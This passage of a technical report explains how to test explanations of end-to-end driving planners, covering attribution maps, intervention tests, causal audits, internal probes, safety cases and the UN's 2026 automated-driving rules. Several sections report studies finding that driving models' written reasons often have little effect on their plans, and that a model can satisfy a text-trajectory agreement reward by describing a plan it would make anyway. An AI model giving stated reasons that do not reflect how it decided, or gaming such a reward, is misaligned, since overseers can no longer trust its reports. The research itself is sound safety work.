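necessity = ‖trajectory with S covered − original trajectory‖

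A region that is sufficient but not necessary may be redundant background, while removing one that is necessary but not sufficient may simply disrupt the network. The program computes a weighted sum of the two measures and selects regions one at a time, choosing whichever improves the sum most. To save time, it ranks groups of neighbouring regions first and then the regions within each group. A region's attribution is how much it improved the sum when it was added.

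Each map is then reduced to three numbers:

- its entropy over all six images;
- how far the attribution spreads within each image;
- the Gini coefficient across cameras, which is 0 if all six contribute equally and 0.83 if only one contributes.

The idea is that a planner that relies on little of its camera input is more likely to plan badly. Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict from these numbers whether the planned trajectory would overlap an obstacle. They report the model's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen collision case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case without a collision. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

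They also made predictions from the scene alone, to check that the maps did not just reflect how crowded the scene was. Three of these controls describe the number of objects and their distribution within and between images. Ten other controls include the vehicle's speed and the number of approaching road users.

| Basis of the prediction | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy only | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
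| Spread within images only | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Gini coefficient only | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| All three map statistics | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Three scene controls | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Ten further scene controls | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Map statistics and the ten controls | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The map statistics carry some information about collisions. The AUROC stayed between 0.76 and 0.78 when Yang and colleagues fitted the model on 80% of the scenes and tested it on the rest. It fell to between 0.64 and 0.73, still above chance, when they replaced their attribution method with RISE, which covers regions at random.

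The advantage over simpler predictors is smaller with the ten further controls, which need no attribution map, than with the first three. It falls to 0.07 for BridgeAD and 0.08 for UniAD. For GenAD, the baseline model with these controls scored 0.48, which is worse than chance, although one of the ten, the vehicle's speed, reached 0.65 alone. That model was probably fitted badly, and its score is not a credible baseline.

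The results for trajectory error are similar. For UniAD, the vehicle's speed was a better warning signal than all three map statistics together (a rank correlation with the error of 0.40, against 0.30), perhaps because UniAD relies heavily on the vehicle's own motion.

All of this is open-loop, so a "collision" only means that a planned trajectory overlaps an object in the recording. The method takes about 3 to 21 minutes per sample, depending on the planner, so it cannot run in a moving car.

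### What an AUROC of 0.77 means in practice

An AUROC summarises all possible alarm thresholds, but a user has to choose one. Suppose the risk scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, one for collisions and one for other cases, with means δ standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(δ/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.77 gives δ = 1.04. If the threshold is set so that 5% of harmless cases cause an alarm, it lies 1.645 standard deviations above their mean, and the share of collisions that also exceed it is

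Φ(1.04 − 1.645) = Φ(−0.60) ≈ 27%

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how often plans lead to collisions, which Yang and colleagues do not report. If 1% of plans led to a collision, close to the 1.3% and 1.6% that Seyam and colleagues found for two other planners on recorded data, there would be 100 such plans in every 10,000. The alarm would flag 27 of them and miss 73, and it would also flag 495 harmless plans. Only 27 of the 522 alarms, about 5%, would be correct.

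| Basis of the prediction | Approximate AUROC | Collisions caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three scene controls | 0.60 | 10% | 2% |
| Ten further scene controls | 0.70 | 18% | 4% |
| Map statistics | 0.77 | 27% | 5% |
| Map statistics and the ten controls | 0.80 | 32% | 6% |

The alarm could save engineers work in choosing which recordings to examine, though it misses nearly three quarters of collisions and is no substitute for a safe planner. The 522 plans that triggered it included 27 collisions, compared with about five expected in a random sample of the same size. Yang and colleagues report a similar benefit for trajectory error. On scenes held back from fitting, the 10% of cases with the highest scores contained 40 to 42% of the tenth with the largest errors.

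The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence. Three numbers cannot describe everything in six images, and a pedestrian at the edge of a van occupies only a few regions of one image, so the planner could ignore that person completely without noticeably changing the entropy. Yang and colleagues warn against treating the AUROC as a safety certificate and recommend independent closed-loop tests.

### What the standards say about explanations

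Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, knew of no explainability standard for automated driving. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, found that no standard in the field explicitly addressed AI trained on data.

The SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, gives guidance on machine learning in Annex D.2, which *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists as "Implications for Machine Learning". ISO classes all of Annex D as informative, meaning that it contains no requirements. A developer therefore cannot fail to comply with the standard by leaving attention maps out of the evidence, and including them does not satisfy any requirement of the annex.

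ISO/PAS 8800 came out in December 2024, after both reviews. ISO says it describes safety-related properties of AI systems that can support an assurance claim, but does not detail specific methods such as deep neural networks. The developer therefore has to choose an explanation method for a planning transformer and show that the method is faithful. Outside the automotive standards, *ISO IEC DTR 5469*, a draft ISO/IEC technical report on functional safety and AI, treats the "degree of transparency and explainability" as one of several characteristics of a system, with other sections on the level of automation and the complexity of the environment.

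Kuznietsov and colleagues call explainable AI essential for safe and trustworthy automated driving. They use the term to cover much more than attention and attribution maps, including planners designed to be interpretable and methods for monitoring and validation. The claim is too strong for the maps alone, because some evidence of safety, such as crash data from driverless fleets, doesn't require explaining any single decision.

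### Which claims a map can support

An attention or attribution map is most useful for finding possible shortcuts in how the planner makes decisions. If the map highlights the stripes of a crossing but not the person on them, the engineer can remove the stripes in simulation and check whether the planner still brakes. A misleading map wastes some time, but it doesn't make an unsafe planner look safe, provided the engineer also investigates possible causes that the map doesn't highlight.

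The risk is greater when a developer uses a map as evidence that the planner works. The table applies the results above to the parked van.

| Claim | Can a map support it? |
|---|---|
| The planner may react to the van instead of the pedestrian | Yes, as a hypothesis to test |
| This recording is worth examining | Yes, as a weak signal with many false alarms |
| The planner saw the pedestrian | No; the highlighted region may have had no effect, or its token may carry information from elsewhere |
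| The planner understood that the pedestrian would keep walking | No; a map has no information about what the planner predicts |
| The vehicle will yield | No; a planner can react to a pedestrian by speeding up to pass first |

For the last claim, a map is also unnecessary, because a tester can check the planned trajectory itself.

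## Testing explanations by intervention, and judging stated reasons

An intervention test checks an explanation that an attention or attribution map can only suggest. An engineer changes one thing in the scene, runs the planner again and measures how the trajectory changes. If a vehicle slows beside a parked van because the van hides the pavement, it should drive faster there when the engineer removes the van.

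### Running an intervention test

For a vehicle that should pass parked vehicles at 32 km/h and otherwise drives at 40 km/h, the test has four steps:

1. Choose the object and write down the expected result. Removing the van should raise the approach speed by 8 km/h, or 2.2 m/s.
2. Remove the van realistically, including its shadow and reflections.
3. Rerun the planner from well before the van, with everything else unchanged.
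4. Compare the difference in speed with a noise baseline, which is how much the speed varies when nothing relevant has changed.

If the speed varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 m/s, two single runs will differ by 2.2 m/s or more by chance about one time in 20. With 20 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.25 m/s, so a change of 2.2 m/s would be clearly distinguishable from chance variation.

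Edited camera images need a second baseline, in which the engineer uses the same program to erase an irrelevant object of similar size, such as a parked car far from the route. If that changes the speed by 1 m/s, the editing itself may account for much of the effect.

Removing the van shows that it matters but not why. The engineer can then replace it with a low trailer of the same width, which leaves the pavement visible. If the vehicle still slows to 32 km/h, the planner is responding to the narrow gap or to parked objects in general. In that case, it may not slow down for a hedge that hides the pavement but leaves the lane wide.

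### How the test can mislead

A poor edit can leave traces of the removed object or damage the rest of the scene. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compared three removal programs. Five people rated the results for realism, completeness, leftover traces and damage elsewhere. The best program, ObjectClear, averaged 4.61 out of 5, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others, probably because it also removes shadows, reflections and glare. The researchers still had to discard some scenes, such as those where a tail light's red glare remained after the vehicle was removed. A planner might brake for that glare, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the vehicle had not mattered.

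Fully automatic editing is riskier because it can change more than intended. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas et al., 2026) shows an edit that was meant to add a stop sign but also warped the street and deleted parked cars. If the plan changes after such an edit, nobody can tell which alteration caused it.

Removing one object at a time also misses objects that duplicate each other's effect, as covering parts of an image does. If a lorry behind the van also hides the pavement, the speed changes only when the engineer removes both. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because 10 objects have 1,024 subsets, but testing all 45 pairs is usually feasible.

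Some effects appear only in closed loop. Suppose the van causes the planner to lower the car's speed by 0.11 m/s in each of 20 successive plans. The total reduction is 2.2 m/s, but a test on a single recorded frame would find only 0.11 m/s, well within the noise.

Recorded motion can also hide an effect. If the recording car slowed down for the van, its speed history still contains that slowing after an editor erases the van from the images. A planner that copies its past motion will keep driving slowly. Manalu and colleagues keep the recorded motion when they remove objects, so their image tests could have this error. A simulated run avoids it by starting before the van has affected the vehicle's speed.

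### A causal audit of an end-to-end planner

Removal tests show which inputs a planner depends on, but not whether it should depend on them. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine these tests with a physical test of relevance. They audited SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner that represents each detected road user, or agent, as a separate set of numbers. For each agent, their program sets these numbers to zero, reruns only the planning part of the network and measures the agent's influence as the change in the planned path. The audit covered 4,016 agents in 81 frames from nuScenes and needed no retraining.

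The physical test gives each agent a relevance score:

ρ = c · max(π, τ) · ω

Here c is the detector's confidence and π is how much the agent, or its predicted short-term movement, overlaps the corridor the vehicle will drive through. The urgency τ rises as the time to collision falls, and is zero for stationary objects outside the corridor. The weight ω is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. The audit treats agents with ρ of at least 0.6 as causal and those below 0.2 as physically irrelevant.

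To find suspicious dependencies, the program divides each agent's influence by the highest influence in the frame and multiplies the result by (1 − ρ). It flags an agent as spurious if this score is above 0.5 and ρ is below 0.6. An agent is therefore flagged only if the planner relies on it heavily and there is little physical reason to do so.

The 150 flagged agents had a mean influence of 0.056, higher than the 0.041 of the 64 causal agents. Guo and colleagues call this a direct sign of causal confusion. However, the comparison is biased towards that conclusion, because agents were flagged only if their influence was at least half the highest in their frame, and the causal agents were not selected this way. Physically irrelevant agents as a whole had a mean influence of 0.005, about a ninth of the causal agents' mean in the same comparison. SparseDrive therefore relies mostly on the right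 agents, although some irrelevant ones influence it strongly.

The audit provides little evidence about how these exceptions affect driving. When Guo and colleagues masked the flagged agents, the average open-loop path error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 m, and the share of plans with a collision rose from 0 to 0.08%. They conclude that open-loop error cannot detect a change in what the planner relies on. That may be true, but the figures would fit equally well if masking had made the plans slightly worse. Only closed-loop tests could settle the question, and Guo and colleagues leave those for future work.

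They also tested the method on 400 artificial scenes where the right answer was known, using a simple planner built to brake for mailboxes in all weather and for billboards in sunshine. The audit found 89% of these shortcuts, and 95% of the objects it flagged were real shortcuts. When objects were flagged by influence alone, only 34% were. In the scene where masking had the largest effect, it increased the distance the planner covered from 23.0 m to 35.9 m.

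A tester can delete physically irrelevant objects and check whether a repaired planner's plan stays the same, but this test is circular if the repair is a filter that already deletes those objects. The filter in this experiment gets a perfect score because no irrelevant objects are left to delete, even though it has removed 67% of all objects. Guo and colleagues therefore inserted new irrelevant objects, and the audit flagged 80% of them. The audit can still miss a shortcut that relies on many agents, each with only a small effect on the plan.

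More seriously, the physical test gives a stationary van parked clear of the corridor a ρ of about zero. If the planner correctly slows down because of the van, the audit will probably flag the van as spurious, and masking it would return the vehicle to 40 km/h. A pedestrian standing still on the pavement also scores about zero, because the higher weight for pedestrians is multiplied by zero. Before using such an audit in a city, a developer would have to add hidden areas and possible movements to the definition of relevance.

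### Information that is present and information that is used

Engineers can also intervene inside the network. They often start with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict a fact about the scene, such as whether a pedestrian is visible, from the network's internal numbers. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the planner uses it.

A simplified planner makes the difference clear. Suppose its planned speed is

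v = 11.1 − 2.2·h₁ + 0·h₂ m/s

where h₁ is 1 if a van stands beside the lane and h₂ is 1 if a pedestrian is visible. A probe can read the pedestrian from h₂ without a single error, yet changing h₂ has no effect on the speed. Changing h₁ from 1 to 0 raises it from 8.9 to 11.1 m/s. Only the edit reveals which number the planner uses.

In a real network, one fact is usually spread over many numbers, and one number responds to several facts. To deal with this, Gagvani and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a planner that uses a single front camera. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the first network's internal numbers as a combination of a few "features", each of which is more likely to stand for one thing than a single number is. Theirs represented the 384 numbers from which the planner generates its candidate trajectories, using at most 24 of 384 features at a time.

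Features that tended to be active together formed four groups, and the most active group identified the route instruction (straight on, left or right) with 98.3% accuracy. The planner receives this instruction as an input, so the result shows only that the information is still present at the last stage, where it is needed for planning.

A further experiment combined 9,000 images with different instructions and past motions. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its combination with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining 67% came from the instruction and past motion. These shares depend on how widely the experiment varied each input, so they don't prove that the planner copies its past motion, but they are a good reason to test whether it does.

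To connect features with what the camera shows, Gagvani and colleagues used an image-editing program to turn green lights red and to add stop signs or pedestrians, then recorded which features responded. Separately, they increased one feature at a time, reran the rest of the planner and measured the change in braking. The two effects matched in direction in 61% of cases, against about 50% by chance, and their correlation was only 0.172. Many features that respond to a red light or a pedestrian therefore have no predictable effect on braking.

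Observing when a feature is active in ordinary driving is also an unreliable guide to what it does. The direction of a feature's association with braking in ordinary driving matched the effect of editing it for 56.7% of features. For path curvature, the figure was only 40.3%. The feature with the most reliable effect on braking belonged to the group associated with fast, straight driving, so its effect could not have been guessed from its group. Increasing it raised braking by 0.7 standard deviations on average, consistently across the scenes tested.

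However, an internal edit can push the network into a state that no real scene would produce, so an effect on the plan doesn't prove that the planner normally uses the feature in that way. All the tests were also open-loop, so finding a feature that increases braking doesn't show that the vehicle will stop for a pedestrian, though it is useful for choosing further experiments.

### Does the written reason affect the plan?

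A vision-language-action (VLA) model might output the sentence "slowing down because the van hides the pavement" and a trajectory that slows down, but the two can agree even if the sentence had no effect on the trajectory. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, notes that some designs compute the text and the trajectory from the same visual features, without making the trajectory depend on the text. In other designs, the text is an input to the trajectory stage but may still have no effect on the trajectory.

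Manalu and colleagues tested this by editing a model's own text while keeping the images the same. They reversed the decision, replaced it with one from another scene, substituted meaningless filler or deleted the text. Because a model may react to any change of wording, they also paraphrased the original text and calculated

effect of meaning = shift after changing the meaning − shift after a paraphrase

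where the shift is the distance between the old and new trajectories. They then compared the result with the shift after blanking the cameras. If a reversed decision moves the trajectory by 0.5 m, a paraphrase by 0.3 m and blank cameras by 5 m, the effect of meaning is 0.2 m, or 4% of the effect of the cameras. (These figures are invented.)

The study tested four models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5. Across the models and benchmarks, changing the meaning of the reasoning text had a small effect compared with blanking the cameras. This finding agrees with an earlier hypothesis, which the study cites, that reasoning in such models is a by-product and not a cause of the plan. The earlier work compared models trained with and without reasoning, so it could not show whether a given trained model used its own reasoning text.

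A planner can be driving correctly even if its plan barely changes when its text is edited. If a tester replaces the sentence about the van with "the pavement is clear, keep your speed", a safe planner should rely on the cameras and still slow down. The test may therefore underestimate how much the model uses its text when text and images agree. But if the plan would have been the same with the opposite sentence, a developer cannot offer the original sentence as the reason for the plan.

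Manalu and colleagues also removed objects that the models had named in their reasons, and let the models write new reasons and plan again. For the van, this has four possible outcomes:

| | Approach speed rises | Approach speed stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New reason omits the van | Agrees with the original reason, although the image may have changed text and plan separately | The plan did not depend on the van |
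| New reason still mentions the van | The plan depended on the van, but the text does not reflect what the cameras show | Neither output responded to the van's removal |

Even the first outcome doesn't show that the text influenced the plan. For that, the engineer also needs to edit the text.

### What CausalDriveBench found

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on one scene, in which the vehicle accelerates through a green light. They replaced each model's reasoning with five alternatives, which called for caution, emergency braking, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. Alpamayo-1.5 planned the same trajectory every time, even when the researchers also hid the camera images and the vehicle's past motion. OpenREAD, another driving model, followed the replacement text only when the images were hidden. The text can therefore influence OpenREAD,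 but the images normally override it. Because the experiment used only one scene, it doesn't show how often this happens.

The benchmark itself contains 7,285 questions about causes in recorded nuScenes scenes and 1,000 reference trajectories for altered versions of them. An object is active if removing it would change what the vehicle does, dormant if it could start to matter within half a second, and a distractor otherwise. A pedestrian waiting at the edge of the van would be dormant under this scheme but irrelevant under Guo and colleagues' physical test.

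Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general vision-language models. The general model Cosmos-Reason-2 scored highest, at 70.6%, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Four driving models scored below chance, including Alpamayo-1.5 at 36.9%. These scores partly measure whether a model follows the answer format, because answers the scoring program could not parse counted as wrong. This is probably why ORION scored 0% on the multiple-choice questions.

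Across the 13 models, the correlation between question scores and trajectory error was about −0.1. Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and planning are decoupled, but with so few models, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Comparing models also cannot show whether any one of them uses its text. The replacement experiment is more direct evidence, although it covered only one scene.

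For the altered scenes, the models received the original images with the change described in words, such as a red light instead of a green one. ORION's trajectory stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases. Other models changed their plans far too much or fell back on a short, generic trajectory. WiseAD was a partial exception, making a meaningful change in the right direction in 48.7% of cases, compared with 20.1% for the next best model. However, WiseAD planned much less accurately than UniDrive-VLA on the original scenes, with an error of 2.91 m compared with 0.68 m.

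### Training models to give faithful reasons

The weak link between reasons and plans may result from how developers train these models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model decided. When people evaluated a leading driving model, better reasoning did not consistently accompany better trajectories. Gammelli and Pavone then trained a planner for faithfulness and report a 4% improvement over the best existing alignment methods and 18% over training on trajectory error, with competitive driving performance. This is evidence that training can strengthen the link, although the 4% gain is modest.

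Rewarding agreement between text and trajectory does not ensure that the trajectory depends on the text. According to Chembu and colleagues, Alpamayo's training included such a reward, yet Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory did not follow the replaced reasons in their scene. A model can earn the reward by learning to describe a plan it would have made anyway.

Agreement between the model's text and its trajectory is still worth monitoring while the vehicle drives, which is the subject of *Drive the Thoughts* (2026). If the model writes that it will slow down for the van but its trajectory continues at 40 km/h, at least one output is wrong. The two are hard to compare because the text refers to things in the scene, while the trajectory is a list of positions. The check also misses cases where both outputs are wrong in the same way, such as when the text wrongly describes the pavement as clear and the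 trajectory maintains speed.

### Explanations as evidence in a safety case

In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) argue that explanations can contribute to safety analysis as well as to public trust. They divide explanations into those produced after the fact, such as attribution maps and edited inputs, and those built into the planner, such as attention and written reasons. For a safety case, it is more useful to sort explanations by the claim they can support.

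Even a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't show whether a planner is safe. A planner can brake solely because of the pedestrian and still hit the pedestrian at 24 km/h because it approached the van at 40 km/h. Explanations help engineers find the cause of a failure, choose the next test and check whether a correction addressed that cause, but the developer still has to measure speeds, reaction times and stopping distances.

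| Explanation | Claim it can support | Check it must pass | Why behavioural tests are still necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | This object may have influenced the plan | Removing the object changes the plan by more than the noise | High attention can have no effect on the plan |
| Attribution map | The output is sensitive to this region | The map changes when the network's weights are randomised, and removal confirms the ranking | Sensitivity to a pedestrian does not mean braking in time |
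| Intervention on the scene | The plan depends on this object in the scenes tested | The edit is realistic, irrelevant edits have little effect, and the result holds in closed loop | The planner may depend on the right object and still respond too late |
| Probe of internal numbers | The network contains this information | The probe works on new scenes and cannot simply recover an input such as the route instruction | The planner may not use the information |
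| Edit of internal numbers | This feature can change the plan | The effect is consistent across scenes and the edited state is realistic | The effect may not occur in ordinary driving |
| Written reason | The model states this reason for its plan | Changing its meaning changes the plan more than a paraphrase does, and removing the named object changes both text and plan | A sound reason can accompany an unsafe trajectory |

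## Correcting, releasing and monitoring the planner

The search at the parked van found that the planner takes 1.2 s to react to a pedestrian who walks backwards into the lane. The developer has to correct this failure under clause 8 of ISO 21448.

Because the specification already requires braking within 0.5 s, only the planner needs to change. The developer has several ways to change it or to limit the harm it can do.

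### Five remedies and the problems they can cause

Every remedy changes the system, so each can introduce a new insufficiency that needs its own test.

| Remedy | Use for the backward walker | New insufficiency | Test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the failure | Add scenes of people who enter the lane while facing away | Braking for people who face away but stay on the pavement | Run scenes in which people load a van and never step out |
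| Restrict the ODD | Avoid shopping streets during delivery hours | Missing the boundary, for instance when a market opens on an unlisted day | Start inside the ODD and cross its boundary without warning |
| Check each trajectory against rules | Reject plans that cannot stop for someone moving towards the lane | Braking hard after rejecting a good plan | Feed the check good and bad plans and count both kinds of error |
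| Arbitrate between two planners | Switch to a conventional planner that ignores which way people face | Switching too late, or back and forth | Force a switch at every step of a run |
| Monitor and fall back | Stop when the scene is unlike the training data | Stopping where a stationary vehicle is dangerous | Trigger the fallback at random points, and in many vehicles at once |

Retraining is the only one of these options that removes the weakness from the network, but the planner can overgeneralize from the new scenes. For example, it may brake hard for someone who is unloading parcels from a van and faces away from traffic for minutes. If it does so at 32 km/h, a driver following 6 m behind with a reaction time of 0.92 s will hit the vehicle, because that driver needs a gap of 8.2 m.

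A restriction can take effect at once. The developer could cap the speed beside parked vehicles at 23 km/h instead of avoiding whole streets. A planner that needs 1.2 s to react would then still stop 0.9 m before a pedestrian who appears 12 m ahead. The cap would add about two seconds for every 50 m of parked vehicles and lead some impatient drivers to overtake riskily.

A rule-based check needs an extremely low error rate because it evaluates so many plans, 36,000 an hour at ten a second. If it wrongly rejects one in a million, the vehicle brakes for no reason about once every 28 hours, or every 1,100 km at 40 km/h. The developer could require two rejections in a row before the vehicle brakes, but this adds 0.1 s. At 32 km/h, the vehicle would then stop 0.1 m short of a pedestrian who appears 12 m ahead, instead of 1.0 m short. The check also needs an object list, which an end-to-end planner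 may not produce. A separate perception system can supply one, but it will share some failures with the planner if both use the same cameras.

In a vehicle with two planners, switching to the conventional one helps only if it happens early enough. Suppose the conventional planner brakes at 6 m/s² as soon as it takes over. At 32 km/h, with the pedestrian 15 m ahead, the arbitrating program has 0.87 s to detect the problem and switch if the vehicle is to stop 0.7 m short of the pedestrian. If the pedestrian is 12 m ahead, it has 0.53 s. Switching back and forth is also dangerous. If the learned planner steers around the van while the conventional one brakes behind it, a vehicle that alternates between them may do neither properly.

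A fallback manoeuvre usually ends with the vehicle stationary, which is not always safe. In December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars when a power failure in San Francisco put the traffic lights out, as Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*. A fleet that stops for a shared reason can block a fire engine's route, and a test with a single vehicle would not reveal this risk.

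Developers can combine remedies, starting with the quickest. Waymo applied an interim remedy to its whole fleet before a recall in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The problem was that, on faster roads, its cars could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping. For the van, the developer could impose the 23 km/h cap immediately, retrain the planner over the following weeks, and lift the cap only after the new version passes its tests.

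### Why retraining reopens the evidence

Because training reduces only the average error, new weights can break scenarios that the old version passed. A total score can hide this. Suppose the old planner fails 5 of 1,000 regression scenarios (tests the team repeats for every version) and the retrained one fails 4. If they share only one failure, retraining corrected four scenarios and broke three. A version that was no better overall would do at least this well half the time, so the lower total is no evidence of improvement. But the three new failures are real, and the team has to investigate them.

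Some evidence survives because it concerns the traffic or another part of the vehicle.

| Evidence | Status after retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazards and acceptance criterion | Valid while the function and the ODD stay the same |
| Rate at which pedestrians emerge | Valid while the vehicle drives the same routes at the same times |
| List of triggering conditions | Still worth testing, but the new network may have others |
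| Validation of simulated brakes | Valid for the conditions tested |
| Validation of simulated camera images | Needs repeating for an end-to-end planner, which may now respond to different flaws in the images |
| Tests of a separate trajectory check | Valid if the check shares nothing with the retrained network, though new kinds of plan need new tests |
| Probability that a failure causes injury | Needs review, because the new planner may fail at higher speeds |
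| Passed scenarios and estimated failure rate | No longer valid |
| Intervention tests of what the planner depends on | No longer valid |

Rerunning the old tests shows whether the planner still passes known scenarios. It reveals little about unknown ones, and the results become weaker evidence each time the team uses them to choose between versions. Each version therefore needs 736 newly drawn trials to support the claim that the planner fails in at most 0.5% of encounters. Repeated submissions also give a bad planner more chances to pass. A team that expects to submit ten versions can keep the total chance of error at 2.5% by running 1,196 trials for each, which takes about ten hours on one simulator.

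Engineers can also run both versions of the planner on the same recordings and examine the moments when their plans differ most. This finds changes that nobody wrote a test for. Because the comparison is open-loop, they then have to rebuild those moments in simulation.

Developers tend to present frequent updates as part of what makes their systems safe. In *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, Blad (2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer describing the company's driving system as "continuously improving". PlusAI, which develops driverless trucks, calls its safety case framework a working document for regularly confirming that its system will operate safely.

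Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, also wants structured processes that keep safety claims valid as the software changes. But in comments to NHTSA, it warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" and asked for independent assessment. That objection is particularly strong for a learned planner. Reviewers can read the changed lines of a conventional program, but they can learn almost nothing from a list of changed weights, so they depend on tests that the developer designed.

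### A safety case for the parked van

Several standards help developers build a safety case. UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires claims, arguments and evidence but leaves the choice of technology and test limits to the developer. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of the whole automated driving system. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety argument for the network and its data.

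The fragment below deals with emerging pedestrians, after the developer has retrained the planner. The figures are the invented ones used throughout the example.

| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The planner seriously injures at most 1e-7 pedestrians per km | Claims 2 and 3 | Other behaviour, such as swerving onto the pavement, needs a share of this limit |
| 2. The vehicle brakes too little for an emerging pedestrian at most 5e-6 times per km | Claims 4 and 5 | A change of routes could raise the number of encounters |
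| 3. At most one such failure in 50 causes a serious injury | Accident data and simulated impact speeds | The retrained planner may fail mainly in the hardest cases |
| 4. At most 1e-3 pedestrians emerge per km | 80 encounters in 100,000 km of driving | The fleet never drove on market days |
| 5. The planner fails in at most 0.5% of encounters | 736 new trials of the final weights, with no failure | The simulator may pass runs that the real car would fail |
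| 6. The planner's reaction time no longer depends on which way a pedestrian faces | Simulated runs that turn the pedestrian and change nothing else | Real pedestrians may differ in ways that the simulator leaves out |

The limits in claims 3, 4 and 5 multiply to give the 1e-7 in claim 1, so an error in any one of them changes the injury rate by the same factor.

Safety engineers call recorded doubts defeaters, because each could defeat the claim beside it. The developer can remove the doubt about claim 4 by driving on market days. The doubt about claim 5 is harder to remove, because the simulator could still produce far too many false passes even after 20 successful repeats on a test track. A reviewer should ask for stronger evidence that the simulator is valid, and should refuse release if the developer cannot provide it. To address the doubt about claim 1, the developer needs either a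 stricter limit on this one behaviour or a separate argument that the other behaviours add almost nothing.

Explanation evidence supports claim 6, which is about what the planner depends on. If the retrained planner reacts within 0.5 s whichever way the pedestrian faces, the developer has reason to think retraining corrected the cause of the problem and not just the planner's behaviour in the recorded scenes. This evidence makes claim 5 more credible for pedestrians unlike those in the trials, but cannot replace the trials.

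The fragment doesn't include an attention map. An engineer may have used one to find the cause, so it belongs in the record of the investigation. A written reason from the planner would also belong in that record, unless tests had shown that changing the reason changes the trajectory.

PlusAI has published the top three levels of its framework for SuperDrive, a driverless truck system built on end-to-end models. Five "pillars" (Understand, Design, Develop, Prove and Deploy) support the overall claim, and more detailed claims support the pillars. Develop covers simulation, track and road tests, and Prove covers how PlusAI collects and curates data, derives the training data and sets performance metrics. Including training data in the argument makes sense because the data replace much of what engineers would otherwise program.

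The published levels show what PlusAI intends to demonstrate but not whether it has done so, because the metrics and reports that serve as evidence are at a lower level. PlusAI's top claim, unlike the one for the van, is that it engineered, tested and validated the system to meet best-practice standards for public roads. A system could satisfy that claim and still exceed a limit such as 1e-7 serious injuries per km if the standards set no such limit.

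### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum made the safety case the centre of its rules for automated driving. The rules apply from SAE Level 3 upwards, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). At Level 3, the vehicle drives itself in certain situations, but the driver must take over when asked. The vehicles covered include cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

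A manufacturer has to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Its main duties are to

- run a safety management system, meaning the organisation's processes for controlling risk, over the whole life of the driving system, and have it audited;
- submit a safety case for the driving system;
- support the case with virtual, track and real-world tests;
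- monitor the vehicles in service and report to the authorities;
- equip each vehicle with a recorder for safety-relevant data.

Authorities can review both the safety management system and the safety case. According to Consumer Reports, the draft includes three kinds of in-service report: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends. A serious injury involving the van would require prompt notification, while a gradual rise in late braking might appear only in a periodic report.

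Consumer Reports supports comparing the planner with a careful driver but says this is insufficient without objective criteria. Two manufacturers could choose different driver models and reach different conclusions about the same planner.

The forum held two votes because its members belong to two treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. Under this agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can go on sale in the others without further checks. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add the same rules to a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

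Under mutual recognition, an approving authority that reviews a safety case badly could admit an unsafe planner to many markets beyond its own country. When Switzerland asked which authorities a provision on competence applied to, the British representative answered that it covered only those granting approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

UN Regulation No. 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, is due to take effect in late January 2027, although the United Nations notification lets a party accept the regulation but delay applying it. The first applicants may have to argue their cases without the guidance on interpreting the rules. It was still a draft in September 2026, with possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

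### The EU, the United States and China

The EU has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, when the European Commission issued *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. A consolidated version appeared in March 2026. The EU backed the UN rules and belongs to the 1958 agreement, so it takes part in mutual recognition.

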